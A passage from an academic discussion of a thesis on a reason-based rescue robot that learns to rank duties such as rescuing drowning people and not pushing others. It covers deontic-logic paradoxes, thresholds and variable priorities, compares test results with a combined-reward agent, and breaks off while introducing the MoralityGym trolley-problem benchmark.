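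The robot would also need to know roughly how much time is left. If the countdown is hidden, it cannot tell which actions are still safe. If the person has a 0.1 chance of drowning at each step, each step of waiting cuts their chance of survival by a tenth, so the robot can minimise the risk only by hurrying. Timely rescue then requires the same behaviour as prompt rescue and loses its main advantage.

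The most serious objection is that the rule does not cover a person who is stuck in the water but not drowning. The premise "a person is drowning" is false in that case, so a robot with no other rule about people in the water will pass by on every delivery. Timely rescue also gives the robot no incentive to arrive before the deadline. Someone who spends fifteen steps in cold water is worse off than someone who spends eight, but a robot guided only by the deadline would treat both rescues as equally good.

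### Timely rescue, then no pushing, then prompt rescue

Dargasz therefore suggests keeping both rescue rules and ranking the rule against pushing between them. Timely rescue ranks highest and prompt rescue lowest, so the robot may push someone to save a life but not just to save time. When no one is in the way, it still hurries.

For this to work, the robot must distinguish "a person is drowning", which triggers timely rescue, from "a person is in the water", which triggers prompt rescue. It must also treat timely rescue as a set of permitted actions and estimate how much time is left. The table shows what happens if the robot meets these conditions and stands in front of an occupied bridge.

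| Situation | Duties that conflict with no pushing | Binding duties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is drowning and there is ample time | Prompt rescue | Timely rescue and no pushing | The robot can wait for the bridge to clear |
| Someone is drowning and there is no time to wait | Timely rescue and prompt rescue | Timely rescue | The robot pushes past and carries out the rescue |
| Someone is drowning and the person on the bridge never leaves | Prompt rescue at first, later timely rescue as well | Timely rescue and no pushing at first, later timely rescue alone | The robot can wait until the last moment and then push |
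| Someone is stuck but not drowning and the person on the bridge never leaves | Prompt rescue | No pushing | The rescue never happens |

When there is ample time, the ranking does what Dargasz wants. The ban on pushing defeats prompt rescue, but timely rescue allows the robot to wait, so timely rescue and the ban on pushing are both binding. Once the bridge is clear, prompt rescue is binding again and the robot hurries across. With this ranking, the robot would have avoided the pushes in those of the 44 test conflicts where the bridge cleared in time.

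When there is no time to wait, the timely rescue rule defeats the no pushing rule. The prompt rescue rule is not binding either, although it requires the same step as timely rescue. In the default theory, a triggered rule defeats any incompatible lower-ranked rule, even if a third rule has defeated the triggered rule, so the no pushing rule still defeats prompt rescue. This does no harm here, because only the fastest route is timely when there is no time to spare.

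The rescue norm has a weakness when the person on the bridge never leaves. The robot waits while it has time, then pushes the person anyway when it can wait no longer, seven steps later on the small map. Pushing at once would have been better for both people, because the delay gains nothing for the person on the bridge and leaves the other in the water for seven more steps, with no step to spare for the rescue. If the robot first pulls out the person it has just pushed, as the rescue network did in the tests, it will reach the other person one step too late.

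A second bridge might not help. As long as the robot can still save the drowning person by pushing, waiting counts as compatible with both timely rescue and the duty not to push. A robot that compares only its next steps therefore has no reason to leave for the other bridge and may stay until pushing is the only option left. To avoid this, it would have to look for a complete route that satisfies both duties and estimate how likely the person in its way is to move.

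If the person in the water is stuck but not drowning, the robot never pushes the person on the bridge. That seems right for a short wait, but if the person on the bridge stays there and there is no other way across, the robot never rescues the person in the water. The only rescue norm that applies to the stuck person requires prompt rescue, and once the norm against pushing defeats it, the robot has no remaining duty to rescue them later.

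Ranking a rule for eventual rescue first would not solve this. At every step, the robot could wait now and rescue the person later, so this rule would never conflict with the rule against pushing, and the robot would keep waiting. A deadline would eventually create a conflict. The designer would then have to decide how long a person may be stuck in the water before the robot may push someone else in to reach them, or give the robot a better option, such as asking the person on the bridge to move.

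Dargasz's agent might also have trouble learning the ranking from corrections. Suppose it has all three rules but no ranking, and it faces an occupied bridge with ample time for the rescue. It may choose the scenario that contains timely rescue and prompt rescue, and push the person. The judge then tells the agent that it should have followed the no-pushing rule. A correction places the missed duty above every rule the agent acted on, so no pushing now ranks above both timely rescue and prompt rescue. Later, when there is no time to wait, the agent obeys the no-pushing rule, and the judge's correction places timely rescue above no pushing. The two rules now outrank each other, and neither is binding when they conflict.

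A designer can avoid the cycle by choosing the training cases carefully. If the person in the water is stuck but not drowning, the rule for timely rescue does not apply, so a correction ranks the rule against pushing above only the rule for prompt rescue. The judge can then rank timely rescue above the rule against pushing by using a case where there is no time to wait.

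## Duties contained in other duties, and duties that follow a violation

One duty can contain another because it covers more individuals. For the case in which a person and an animal are drowning in different places, Dargasz proposes three rules:

- The general rule: if a living being is drowning, normally rescue living beings.
- The person rule: if a person is drowning, normally rescue persons.
- The animal rule: if an animal is drowning, normally rescue animals.

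With only the general rule, a robot would treat a drowning person and a drowning dog alike. The narrower rules let it rank one above the other.

### A dog nearer than a person

Suppose a dog is drowning two moves to the robot's left and a person is drowning three moves to its right. Pulling either out takes one more action.

| Order of rescue | Dog out after | Person out after | Both out after |
|---|---|---|---|
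| Dog first | 3 actions | 9 actions | 9 actions |
| Person first | 10 actions | 4 actions | 10 actions |

If every rescue must be as fast as possible, the general rule and the animal rule both require a step to the left. The person rule requires a step to the right, so it conflicts with both. Without a ranking, there are two proper scenarios, one containing the general and animal rules and one containing only the person rule.

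If the robot picks the first scenario and heads for the dog, the moral judge tells it that it should have rescued the person. This one correction ranks the person rule above both rules the robot was acting on. The robot needs both rankings because the general rule also led it to the dog.

Every person is a living being, so rescuing all living beings includes rescuing all persons. But rescuing all living beings promptly does not include rescuing all persons promptly, because the fastest way to get all living beings out leaves the person in the water for five extra actions. If a designer encoded the rule that prompt rescue of living beings implies prompt rescue of persons, this would disable the general rule here, because the robot also has the information that it cannot fulfil both.

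Once the person is out of the water, the robot doesn't need the animal rule to turn to the dog, because the general rule covers dogs too. As Dargasz points out, the general rule also covers classes for which the robot has never learned a rule. It would help when the robot cannot tell whether a struggling shape is a child or a dog, because the robot can still recognise a living being. The drawback is that the rule also applies to insects, such as wasps, that fall into the river.

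Narrower rules are necessary when duties to two classes of beings should rank differently against a third duty. Dargasz's robot learned to rank rescue above the duty not to push people in a world where only people drowned. If a designer then widened the rescue rule to all living beings, the robot would push a person off the bridge to save a hedgehog. A judge who objected would create a cycle in the ranking, which leaves neither duty binding. It would be safer to keep the old rule and add a general rescue rule ranked below the duty not to push.

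Dargasz's agent trains a separate network for each moral goal, although rescuing a dog takes much the same moves as rescuing a person. Dargasz suggests storing the type of action separately from its object, so that one network could be used for both rules. That network would need an input specifying whom to rescue, because otherwise the agent would stop to rescue the dog on its way to the person.

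### Whether a duty passes to everything it implies

Duties can also contain one another logically, as a duty to rescue someone and report the accident contains a duty to report the accident. Standard deontic logic, the best-known logic of obligation, generalises from such cases. It writes O*p* for "it is obligatory that *p*" and adds three principles to ordinary logic:

- Necessitation: if *p* is a logical truth, then O*p*.
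- Distribution: if O(*p* → *q*), then O*p* → O*q*.
- No conflicts: if O*p*, then not O¬*p*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) derives a further rule, inheritance, from the first two:

1. Suppose that *p* → *q* is a logical truth.
2. By necessitation, O(*p* → *q*).
3. By distribution, O*p* → O*q*.

So whatever an obligation logically implies is also obligatory. The usual interpretation of the logic gives the same result. Under that interpretation, O*p* is true if *p* holds in every ideal world, meaning every possible world where everything is as it should be. Anything *p* implies must also hold in those worlds.

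The rule requires a logical truth because an ordinary true conditional would be too weak. In this logic, "if *p*, then *q*" is true whenever *p* is false, so if a true conditional were enough, a single neglected duty would make everything obligatory. "Prompt rescue implies timely rescue" is not a logical truth, since it fails when two people have different deadlines. Someone who accepts inheritance may therefore apply it to the rescue duties only where the implication holds in every ideal world.

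Ross's paradox, named after the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross, not W. D. Ross, shows why the rule is troubling. Suppose you ought to post a letter. Posting it implies posting or burning it, so by the rule you ought to post or burn it, and you can fulfil this new obligation by burning it. Likewise, a robot that ought to rescue someone also ought to rescue them or deliver its package, and it can fulfil that obligation by delivering the package and ignoring the person.

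In the Good Samaritan paradox, a duty to help implies that something bad ought to happen. The Samaritan ought to help a traveller whom robbers have attacked. If he helps such a traveller, robbers have attacked someone, so by inheritance it ought to be the case that robbers have attacked someone. Lennart Åqvist found a similar problem with knowledge. A lifeguard ought to know that a swimmer is drowning, but people can know only what is true, so by inheritance the swimmer ought to be drowning.

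### Replies to the paradoxes

Some philosophers keep the inheritance rule and explain the oddity of Ross's example by how people ordinarily talk. Telling someone to post the letter or burn it suggests that either will do, and a speaker who knew that the letter ought to be posted would simply say so. On this view, the derived obligation is real but misleading to mention. This doesn't solve the problem for a program that picks one obligation from a list and fulfils it, because the program could pick the derived obligation and fulfil it by burning the letter.

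Héctor-Neri Castañeda and others answer the Good Samaritan paradox by treating the duty as conditional, so that if robbers attack a traveller, one ought to help him. The attack is then a condition of the duty, not part of what ought to happen. Default rules already have this form. In "if a person is drowning, normally rescue them", the drowning is the premise, and the robot has no duty to bring it about.

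Others, including Frank Jackson, Lou Goble and Sven Ove Hansson, reject inheritance itself. Doing so blocks both paradoxes but also some sensible inferences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone ought to visit Tom, and ought to hand him a letter if they visit. Without inheritance, it no longer follows that they ought to hand over the letter.

A designer can also keep the implied duties and restrict what the agent acts on. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) encodes Ross's example in a language in which a solver searches for consistent sets of statements. The program derives an obligation to post the letter but never one to burn it. It initially allows the agent to do both. Adding a constraint that nobody can both post and burn the same letter rules out burning, because the obligation to post it remains. The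 implied duty to post or burn the letter is therefore harmless as long as the agent must also post it.

Dargasz's agent also distinguishes what its belief set contains from what it acts on. If it accepts prompt rescue, its belief set also contains "prompt rescue or delivery", but it acts only on the conclusions of its rules, so it cannot fulfil its duty by making the delivery.

If the duty not to push overrides the duty of prompt rescue, "timely rescue" and "prompt rescue or delivery" both lose their support, although only timely rescue should still apply. Both are derived from prompt rescue in the same way, but the danger of drowning is also a direct reason for timely rescue, while "prompt rescue or delivery" has no other basis. A designer should therefore write a separate rule for an implied duty if it would still matter after the original duty went unfulfilled or was overridden.

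### Chisholm's four sentences

A contrary-to-duty obligation takes effect when someone has violated another obligation. For example, a person who breaks a promise ought to apologise. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that standard deontic logic cannot express such obligations properly, using four sentences:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
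3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

All four could be true at once, and none seems to follow from the others. With *g* for "Jones goes" and *t* for "Jones tells them", the most natural translation leads to a contradiction:

1. O*g*
2. O(*g* → *t*)
3. ¬*g* → O¬*t*
4. ¬*g*
5. O*t*, from lines 1 and 2 by distribution.
6. O¬*t*, from lines 3 and 4.
7. Not O¬*t*, from line 5 by the ban on conflicts. This contradicts line 6.

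Translating the conditionals differently removes the contradiction but makes one sentence redundant. If the third becomes O(¬*g* → ¬*t*), it follows from O*g* by inheritance. If the second becomes *g* → O*t*, it follows from ¬*g*, since a conditional with a false condition counts as true.

Allowing obligations to conflict does not help much either. Jones would then have one obligation to tell his neighbours and another not to. By the same argument that produced a duty to throw Sam into a canal, this conflict would lead to what logicians call deontic explosion, in which Jones is obliged to do everything, including setting fire to his neighbours' house.

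The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes a milder problem, called the pragmatic oddity. If you ought to keep a promise and, having broken it, ought to apologise, standard deontic logic combines the two into an obligation to keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it. On the bridge, the robot would have to push nobody and rescue the person it had pushed.

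### Gentle murder

James Forrester's example of 1984 brings contrary-to-duty obligations and inheritance together. Doe ought not to kill his mother, but if he does kill her, he ought to do it gently. Suppose he is going to kill her. With *k* for the killing and *m* for a gentle killing:

1. O¬*k*
2. *k* → O*m*
3. *k*
4. O*m*, from lines 2 and 3.
5. *m* → *k* is a logical truth, because a gentle killing is a killing.
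6. O*k*, from lines 4 and 5 by inheritance. This conflicts with line 1.

Rejecting inheritance blocks the last step, but Doe still has an obligation to kill his mother gently, which is hard to accept while he can refrain from killing her. Many logicians therefore let a conditional obligation take effect only once its condition is settled, meaning that nobody can avoid it any longer. Doe's intention to kill does not settle the condition because he can still refrain, but a fall into the river is settled once the person is in the water.

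### Worlds that are better or worse

*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues, 2020) traces the difficulty with duties that follow a violation to the division of worlds into ideal and non-ideal ones. In its example, a town of cat lovers forbids dogs. Houses with a dog must have a fence, and houses without one must not. No ideal world contains a dog, so no ideal world contains a fence, and the standard interpretation cannot make a fence obligatory for any house. It also treats a fenced dog and a loose dog as equally non-ideal.

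Grading the worlds solves this. If every comparison changes one feature and keeps the rest equal, the town's rules give the following order, from best to worst:

1. No dog and no fence.
2. No dog, but a fence.
3. A dog and a fence.
4. A dog and no fence.

A conditional obligation depends on what is true in the best worlds where its condition holds. The best world with a dog also has a fence, so a dog owner ought to put one up. The best world overall has neither a dog nor a fence, so the owner still ought not to have the dog. Calegari and colleagues store such comparisons in conditional preference networks, which list the preferred value of each feature given the values of other features.

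Similarly, it is best if the robot pushes nobody, worse if it pushes someone and pulls them out, and worst if it pushes someone and doesn't pull them out. Hatschka and colleagues warn against turning a contrary-to-duty obligation into an exception, because doing so loses this order. The norm "Push nobody unless you rescue them afterwards" would make pushing and rescuing someone as acceptable as not pushing them at all.

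Won (2021) argues in *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited* that graded worlds still cannot represent contrary-to-duty obligations adequately, because "ought" can state either a general rule or a judgement about a particular situation. Dargasz's agent already distinguishes the two, as default rules and binding obligations. Saint Croix and Thomason think that Chisholm's example has no single solution because it raises several separate problems.

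### Recent work on deontic explosion

José Carmo and Andrew Jones have developed a series of logics for these cases since 1997. One version separates ideal obligations from actual ones. In the promise example, you ideally ought to keep the promise and not apologise, but once you have decided to break it, you actually ought to apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear which kind should guide action. Nobody can follow both, and "ought" seems to mean the same thing in each. The encyclopedia suggests a simpler reading, that these are ordinary obligations in force at different times.

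Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, found a limited form of explosion in the version that Carmo and Jones published in 2022. A student can get an A, B, C, D or F in an exam, and the argument uses only the first four grades:

1. If the grade is A or B, it ought to be A. If it is C or D, it ought to be C.
2. Among A and B, "A or C" amounts to A. Among C and D, it amounts to C. In both cases, then, the grade ought to be A or C.
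3. An obligation that holds in two contexts also holds in the context that combines them. So if the grade is A, B, C or D, it ought to be A or C.
4. Suppose the student can no longer get an A. "A or C" is still possible, so it remains obligatory among B, C and D.
5. Among those grades, "A or C" amounts to C. The student therefore ought to get a C, although a B is available.

As in Ross's paradox, the problem comes from keeping an "or" after the reason for it is gone. "A or C" was a sensible summary while A was possible, but it doesn't rank C against B. A rescue robot that reasoned this way could lose its best option and then conclude that it must skip the second best.

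Kjos-Hanssen also proved that the strongest version of the 1997 system has only three kinds of model. In one, there are no obligations. In another, the only obligations are to bring about what is certain anyway. In the third, exactly one world is forbidden, and the only real obligation is to avoid it. After a violation, only the forbidden world remains, so there are no alternatives for a second duty to distinguish. The system cannot distinguish pushing someone and then rescuing them from pushing someone and leaving them to drown. Kjos-Hanssen checked all these results with the proof assistant Lean.

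### After the robot has pushed someone

Horty's default theory avoids Chisholm's contradiction. Suppose Jones has three default rules: go, tell if you go, and do not tell if you do not go. The background facts include that he does not go, which contradicts the conclusion of the first rule, so that rule is conflicted. The second rule has a false premise. The only proper scenario contains the rule against telling. This is the right advice for Jones, but the result no longer includes his duty to go, so it does not show that he violated that duty.

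Forrester's example suggests that the background facts should not include predictions about the robot's own avoidable actions. If a designer included the prediction "the robot will push someone", the rule against pushing would likewise be dropped, and a rule such as "if you push someone, push gently" could guide the robot instead. The bridge labels avoid this problem because they describe only the present state.

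Once the robot has pushed someone into the water, the label "a person is drowning" becomes true and the ordinary rescue rule takes effect, so the robot goes to help without a special contrary-to-duty rule. But the label is the same whether the person slipped or the robot pushed them, so the agent's reasoning doesn't record that it caused the harm.

Whether that matters depends on whether the robot owes its victim more than it owes others. W. D. Ross would say it does, since he counted making up for past wrongs as a duty in its own right. Dargasz also mentions the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that doing harm is worse than allowing it, even if the outcome is the same. If the person the robot pushed drowns, the robot has killed them, whereas it has only failed to save a person who slipped and drowned. Philosophers disagree about whether this difference matters morally, and the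 doctrine's critics can point out that the two people are equally innocent and in equal danger.

Suppose the robot pushed one person in order to reach another who had slipped. If it can save both, it should first rescue whoever has less time left. This is usually the person who slipped, because the pushed person has only just fallen in. Rescuing the pushed person first could let the other die, which would defeat the purpose of the push. If the robot can save only one, the pushed person's claim to be rescued is at its strongest, but then the robot should not have pushed anyone, because it has at best exchanged one death for another. The robot should therefore consider that claim before it pushes, by checking whether it will be able to save both people, which Dargasz's agent does not do.

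A designer could record the cause with a new label, "the robot pushed this person". The judge would need this label to teach the robot anything about making amends, because a correction has to name a label as its reason. The robot could then learn a rule to rescue people it has pushed, which is a narrower version of the ordinary rescue rule, just as the person rule is a narrower version of the general one. But a correction might rank the narrower rule above the ordinary one in every situation, and the robot would then turn back for the person it pushed even when somebody else was about to drown. It would be better to use the label only to break ties between people with equally urgent needs.

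The label would also be useful after the rescue. Once everyone is out of the water, the rescue rule no longer applies, but the person the robot pushed may still be due an explanation, an apology or compensation. The robot can report what it did, including whether it pushed them to carry out a rescue or just to make a delivery. The people who deployed it need to know this before they can make amends.

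## Conflicting duties: rankings, thresholds and the bridge tests

The fixed ranking that Dargasz's robot learned puts the duty to rescue above the duty not to push, even when the bridge would soon be clear or the rescue is unlikely to succeed. Dargasz considers this a notable limitation and sketches two ways to take expected results into account. In the first, a good enough rescue fulfils the duty, so the robot can often wait without breaching it. In the second, the ranking changes with what the robot expects to happen.

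### Rescues that are good enough

Researchers who study human decisions speak of "satisficing" when a person takes an option that meets a set standard instead of searching for the best one. A robot could treat its duty to rescue in the same way. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the return it expects from the rescue if it takes action *a* now and follows its rescue policy afterwards. An action then fulfils the duty if this estimate exceeds a threshold, τ:

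𝒯₁(prompt rescue) = {*a* : *Q*(*s*, *a*) > τ}

Suppose the robot stands at the northern end of the bridge, where completing an unobstructed rescue with its eighth action is worth about 0.48, as before. Standing still for one step first lowers the value to 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. If τ is 0.4, standing still fulfils the duty to rescue and pushes nobody, so the robot finds no conflict and accepts both duties as binding. It would still need a new policy that selects actions that fulfil both duties, because its present rescue policy would keep choosing the step onto the bridge.

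A threshold on discounted return makes the robot treat distance as urgency. If the fastest rescue took eleven actions, waiting one step would lower its value to about 0.31, which is below τ. The robot would then find a conflict and push, even if the person would drown only after fifteen steps and the robot had four steps to spare.

The hidden countdown causes a worse problem. While nobody moves, the robot's estimate for standing still is the same at the seventh step as at the first. If the person on the bridge doesn't move, the estimate stays above τ and the robot can wait until the other person drowns. A threshold can therefore replace a deadline only if the robot has some information about time.

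Dargasz's own worry is about the robot's explanations. If asked why it is standing still, the robot could cite only its two binding rules, one against pushing and one for rescuing people as fast as possible. But anyone watching can see that it is not going as fast as possible, and people who notice the mismatch may stop trusting it. An accurate explanation would also have to include the threshold that made waiting count as a prompt rescue.

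### Rules that rank other rules

Horty's variable-priority default theory can bring the threshold into the reasons. Rules can determine the ranking, which is no longer a separate, fixed part of the theory. Each rule δ₁, δ₂ and so on has a name, *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, that the conclusions of other rules can refer to. The statement *d*₁ ≺ *d*₂ means that δ₂ has priority over δ₁. The background facts, *W*, include the principles that no rule has priority over itself and that priority is transitive.

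The ranking then depends on the scenario. In a scenario *S*, rule δ′ outranks rule δ if

*W* ∪ Conc(*S*) ⊢ *d* ≺ *d*′

so a rule about priorities affects the ranking only if the reasoner accepts it.

As before, let δ₁ be the rule against pushing and δ₂ the rule for prompt rescue. Dargasz adds two rules that share a condition, *prem*:

- *prem*: there is an action *a* that is safe for no pushing and for which *Q*(*s*, *a*) > τ
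- δ₃: *prem* → *d*₂ ≺ *d*₁
- δ₄: ¬*prem* → *d*₁ ≺ *d*₂

No pushing comes first if some safe action leaves the expected return from the rescue above the threshold. Otherwise rescue comes first. (The thesis prints the two conclusions the other way round, but its explanation of them gives the ranking shown here.)

Suppose the robot is about to collide with someone, and *prem* is true because standing still is worth 0.43 and τ is 0.4. The background facts then contain *B*, *D*, *prem* and the statement that the robot cannot fulfil both duties. The ranking comes out as follows:

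1. The premise of δ₃ is true and nothing opposes its conclusion, so every proper scenario must include δ₃.
2. Any scenario with δ₃ contains *d*₂ ≺ *d*₁, so δ₁ outranks δ₂ in it.
3. δ₁ therefore defeats δ₂, and no proper scenario can include δ₂.
4. The scenario with δ₁ and δ₃ contains exactly the rules that are binding in it, so it is the only proper one.

The robot can now explain its choice better. It ranked the norm against pushing first because standing still left the rescue with an expected return of 0.43, above the required 0.4. This threshold appears in a premise, so anyone who inspects the rules can find it. However, few people would know what a return of 0.4 means, so a designer would do better to state the condition as a probability of arriving in time. The risk threshold of 0.8 for safe actions is also still hidden.

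The two rules have other faults. *Prem* requires that a suitable action exist, but nothing makes the robot take it. Once the duty not to push has overridden the duty of prompt rescue, the robot goes back to its delivery unless it also has a duty of timely rescue, as it does in the three-level ranking described earlier.

The rules also fail when a rescue is impossible. If the person will drown in five steps and the fastest rescue takes eight, every action has an expected return of zero. *Prem* is then false, rescue takes priority, and the robot pushes someone without saving anyone. A low return after waiting can mean either that waiting is dangerous or that nothing will help. To tell these apart, the robot would have to compare the return from waiting with the return from going at once.

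The table compares the three methods when the robot is in front of an occupied bridge. It assumes that the robot can see the countdown, that an unobstructed rescue takes eight actions and that τ is 0.4. With the threshold on the duty, rescue ranks first if a conflict remains.

| Method | There is time to wait | There is no time to wait | It is already too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking, rescue first | Pushes | Pushes | Pushes in vain |
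| Threshold on the duty | May wait, with both duties binding | Pushes | Has a duty that no action fulfils |
| Variable priorities | Does not push, but may resume its delivery | Pushes | Pushes in vain |

### Who should choose the threshold

Dargasz calls numbers like τ "ethical hyperparameters". A hyperparameter is a setting, such as the discount factor, that programmers choose before training, normally by picking whatever works best. Dargasz argues that the moral judge should instead set τ through feedback, as it does the rules, because τ determines when the robot may push someone. The judge should also be free to set no threshold, since some people reject the idea that a duty to rescue can be fulfilled "well enough".

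How the judge would set the threshold is an open question. A correction currently consists of a duty and a fact, and neither can include a number. The threshold might instead be inferred from cases. If the judge objects when the robot waits at an expected return of 0.3 but not at 0.5, the threshold should lie between them, and further cases would narrow the range. But the judge would see people and positions, not returns. Two cases that look equally urgent to a person may have different returns because one rescue is farther away, and no single threshold would then fit the judge's answers.

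The choice of threshold also affects people who have no part in making it, since a high threshold favours whoever is in the water and a low one favours whoever is on the bridge. This is a good reason not to leave the decision to the programmer, or to any judge who answers only to the robot's owner.

### The tests on the small map

Dargasz tested the fixed ranking against a different kind of agent. The reason-based robot's delivery and rescue networks each trained for 3,000 episodes, and a programmed judge then corrected the robot's reasoning for 100 episodes, teaching it to put rescue first. The other agent used no rules or inference. It had a single network, which trained for 30,000 episodes on one combined reward, weighted so that the best policy would always put rescuing people and not pushing them ahead of the delivery. Neither agent could see the countdown to drowning.

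Both then went through 1,000 test episodes on the small map with one bridge.

| Result over 1,000 episodes | Reason-based robot | Combined-reward agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Episodes with a rescue | 631 | 874 |
| Pushes | 44 | 0 |

Each agent made a rescue in every episode in which someone was in the water, but they differed in how often that happened. The raw counts are therefore not comparable, although the combined-reward agent seems to have rescued far more people. The reason-based robot went about its delivery until someone fell in, and it had often finished before the person on the shore reached the dangerous square. The combined-reward agent had learned where the fall would happen, so it put off its delivery and waited at that square. This meant it was present for more falls and collected more rewards. It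 had no reason to do anything but wait, because its reward included nothing for preventing a fall.

Pushes are a fairer basis for comparing the two agents. The reason-based robot pushed someone in each of its 44 conflicts, whereas the combined-reward agent stood still until the bridge was clear. The combined-reward agent lost 1 point, before weighting, for each push, while waiting one step still left time for the rescue and only slightly reduced the reward for it.

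The reason-based robot may not have saved time by pushing. After it pushes someone, it spends one action pulling them out before going on. If the bridge would have cleared after one step, the robot would have reached the drowning person just as soon by waiting, so the push harmed one person without helping the other.

Dargasz nevertheless sees the behaviour of the combined-reward agent as a fault. The agent had in effect discovered the hidden countdown by trial and error, and it relied on details of one map that might not hold elsewhere, which is known in machine learning as overfitting. If people fell in at random places, waiting at one of them would delay deliveries and save nobody. The fixed ranking could not depend on such details because it came from a judge who was assumed not to know how long people stay afloat.

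The criticism of the agent's habit of waiting is convincing at the dangerous square but weaker at the bridge. Real people can usually stay afloat for a while, and a robot that had learned roughly how long would have information relevant to its decision. But it should not treat the fifteen steps from one map as true of everyone. Dargasz suggests training such an agent on maps with varied drowning times but did not test one, because the method for weighting its reward works only where the result of each action is certain.

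### When drowning is a matter of chance

In another series of tests, Dargasz made drowning random and gave each collision a 50% chance of pushing someone into the water. The reason-based robot received no further training. Every episode started in the bridge dilemma, so the robot faced a conflict in all 1,000 episodes of each test.

| Chance of drowning per step | Episodes with a rescue | Pushes |
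|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 761 | 456 |
| 0.11 | 719 | 458 |
| 0.3 | 413 | 450 |

The thesis misprints the second probability as 0.1, but the next sentence shows it was 0.11. It is also unclear which map the robot was on. The chapter describes the small map with only randomness added, whereas the appendix lists a nine-by-nine map with three bridges and four people walking about.

The robot made its delivery and put rescue first in every episode. Dargasz treats this consistency as a strength and calls it moral robustness, meaning that an agent's behaviour changes in morally significant ways only in proportion to morally significant changes in its situation. A rise from 0.1 to 0.11 hardly seems significant, but an agent that learns from rewards might switch from waiting to pushing at that point because pushing now has the higher expected return.

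But by the same definition, a robot that never changes its behaviour is not robust either if a rise from 0.1 to 0.3 is significant enough to call for a change. The tests show that the robot avoids unjustified changes, as any agent with a fixed ranking would, but they don't show whether it also misses justified ones.

### Whether the robot acted justifiably

Dargasz argues that an action is morally justifiable if normative reasons sufficiently support it. The robot had a reason to rescue, and it had learned from the judge that this reason outweighs the one against pushing. Given that the judge did not know how soon the person would drown or how likely a collision was to push someone in, putting rescue first is a plausible policy, and failed rescues do not make it a worse one. On this view, the fall from 761 rescues to 413 is no evidence that the robot behaved less ethically, and people should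 assess such a robot by inspecting its reasoning rather than counting its rescues.

One objection is that the robot ignored its chances of success, since it pushed about as many people when most rescues failed as when most succeeded. Dargasz accepts that a robot should in principle be able to consider expected results.

A rough estimate suggests that whether pushing or waiting leads to more deaths may depend on the drowning risk. Suppose the bridge would have cleared after one step, and each person pushed spent just one step at risk. At a drowning risk of 0.1, waiting would have prevented at most a tenth of the 761 rescues, or about 76, while about 46 of the 456 other people pushed into the same water would have drowned. At a risk of 0.3, waiting would have prevented at most 124 rescues, while about 135 of the 450 people pushed would have drowned.

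So going at once may have prevented more deaths than it caused at the lower risk, but probably caused more than it prevented at the higher one. The estimate overstates the benefit of going at once, because whenever the robot stopped to pull out someone it had pushed, the first person had to wait a step anyway. Dargasz does not report how many of the pushed people drowned, so readers cannot check the estimate against the tests. The estimate also counts only deaths, and someone who thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one would favour waiting at the lower risk too.

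The appeal to ignorance can therefore justify a ranking chosen before anyone has tested the robot, but not one chosen by a judge who has seen the results. Dargasz replies that the probabilities belong to one simulated world, and that a judge should ignore them unless they reflect how people drown in reality. If they do, the judge should take the results into account. The judge should also consider signs from the person in the water, since frantic movements suggest that little time is left and calm ones that there is more.

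Under a fixed ranking, however, the judge could make little use of this information. Suppose the judge concludes that the robot should push only when the rescue has a good chance of success. The only alternative is to reverse the ranking, but then the robot would refuse to push even when pushing was certain to save a life. The agent would need variable priorities, or separate rules for urgent and less urgent cases, to represent the judge's view.

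### Moving the agents to changed maps

If reasons carry over better than learned behaviour, the reason-based robot should cope better when the world changes. Dargasz also included the combined-reward agent in the tests described earlier, which moved either the place where people fall in or the person blocking a bridge.

| Change and agent | Original map | Changed map, no retraining |
|---|---|---|
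| Fall moved: reason-based | Rescues in 536 of 537 episodes with a fall, 17 pushes | Rescues in 99 of 396, no pushes |
| Fall moved: combined reward | Rescues in 877 of 877, no pushes | Rescues in 61 of 791, 7 pushes |
| Blocker moved: reason-based | 1,000 deliveries, no pushes | 1,000 deliveries, 438 pushes |
| Blocker moved: combined reward | 1,000 deliveries, no pushes | 477 deliveries, 195 pushes |

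Both agents did badly on the changed maps. The reason-based robot still rescued someone in a quarter of the episodes where someone fell in, compared with one in thirteen for the other agent, but it also pushed more than twice as many people in the second test. Although its rules and ranking still applied, its networks had learned the old map.

The reason-based robot's advantage was that it needed less retraining. When the location of the fall changed, it needed only a new rescue network, trained for 7,000 episodes. The combined-reward agent needed a recalculated weighting and another 30,000 episodes of training. It then made rescues in all 817 episodes with a fall and pushed nobody. When the blocker moved, the reason-based robot needed two new networks, so its advantage was smaller.

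These results do not isolate the effect of reasoning. Dargasz gave the reason-based robot convolutional networks, which are suited to reading a map as a grid, and gave the other agent a simpler feedforward network. Some of the difference between the agents may come from their networks. Replaceable parts are also a benefit of having several networks, which a designer could use without any explicit rules.

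The reason-based robot also worked on a larger, nine-by-nine map with three bridges, four people walking and twenty steps before anyone drowned. It made all 1,000 deliveries and rescued someone in 568 of the 577 episodes with a person in the water. It again pushed someone in every conflict, 40 times in all. There was no other robot to compare it with, because calculating the weighting for the combined reward had not finished after two hours.

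### A benchmark for strict rankings

The bridge tests involve two duties and one ranking. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader test, with 98 small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. In the classic version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one.

Each world has a "morality chain", a list of norms in strict order of priority. An agent receives a score between 0 and 1 on each norm, and its overall score is a weighted average. The lowest norm has a weight of 1. The weight of each higher norm is 1 plus the sum of the weights below it, all divided by a small number, β. With β at 0.01, two norms have weights of 1 and 200, and a third above them would have a weight of 20,200.

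In one world the agent can do nothing and let five people die, pull a lever so that three others die, or push a bystander in front of the trolley, which kills only the bystander. The norms are to cause no personal harm, which rules out pushing, and to minimise deaths. Their order decides which choice scores best:

| Choice | Deaths | Score with no personal harm first | Score with fewest deaths first |
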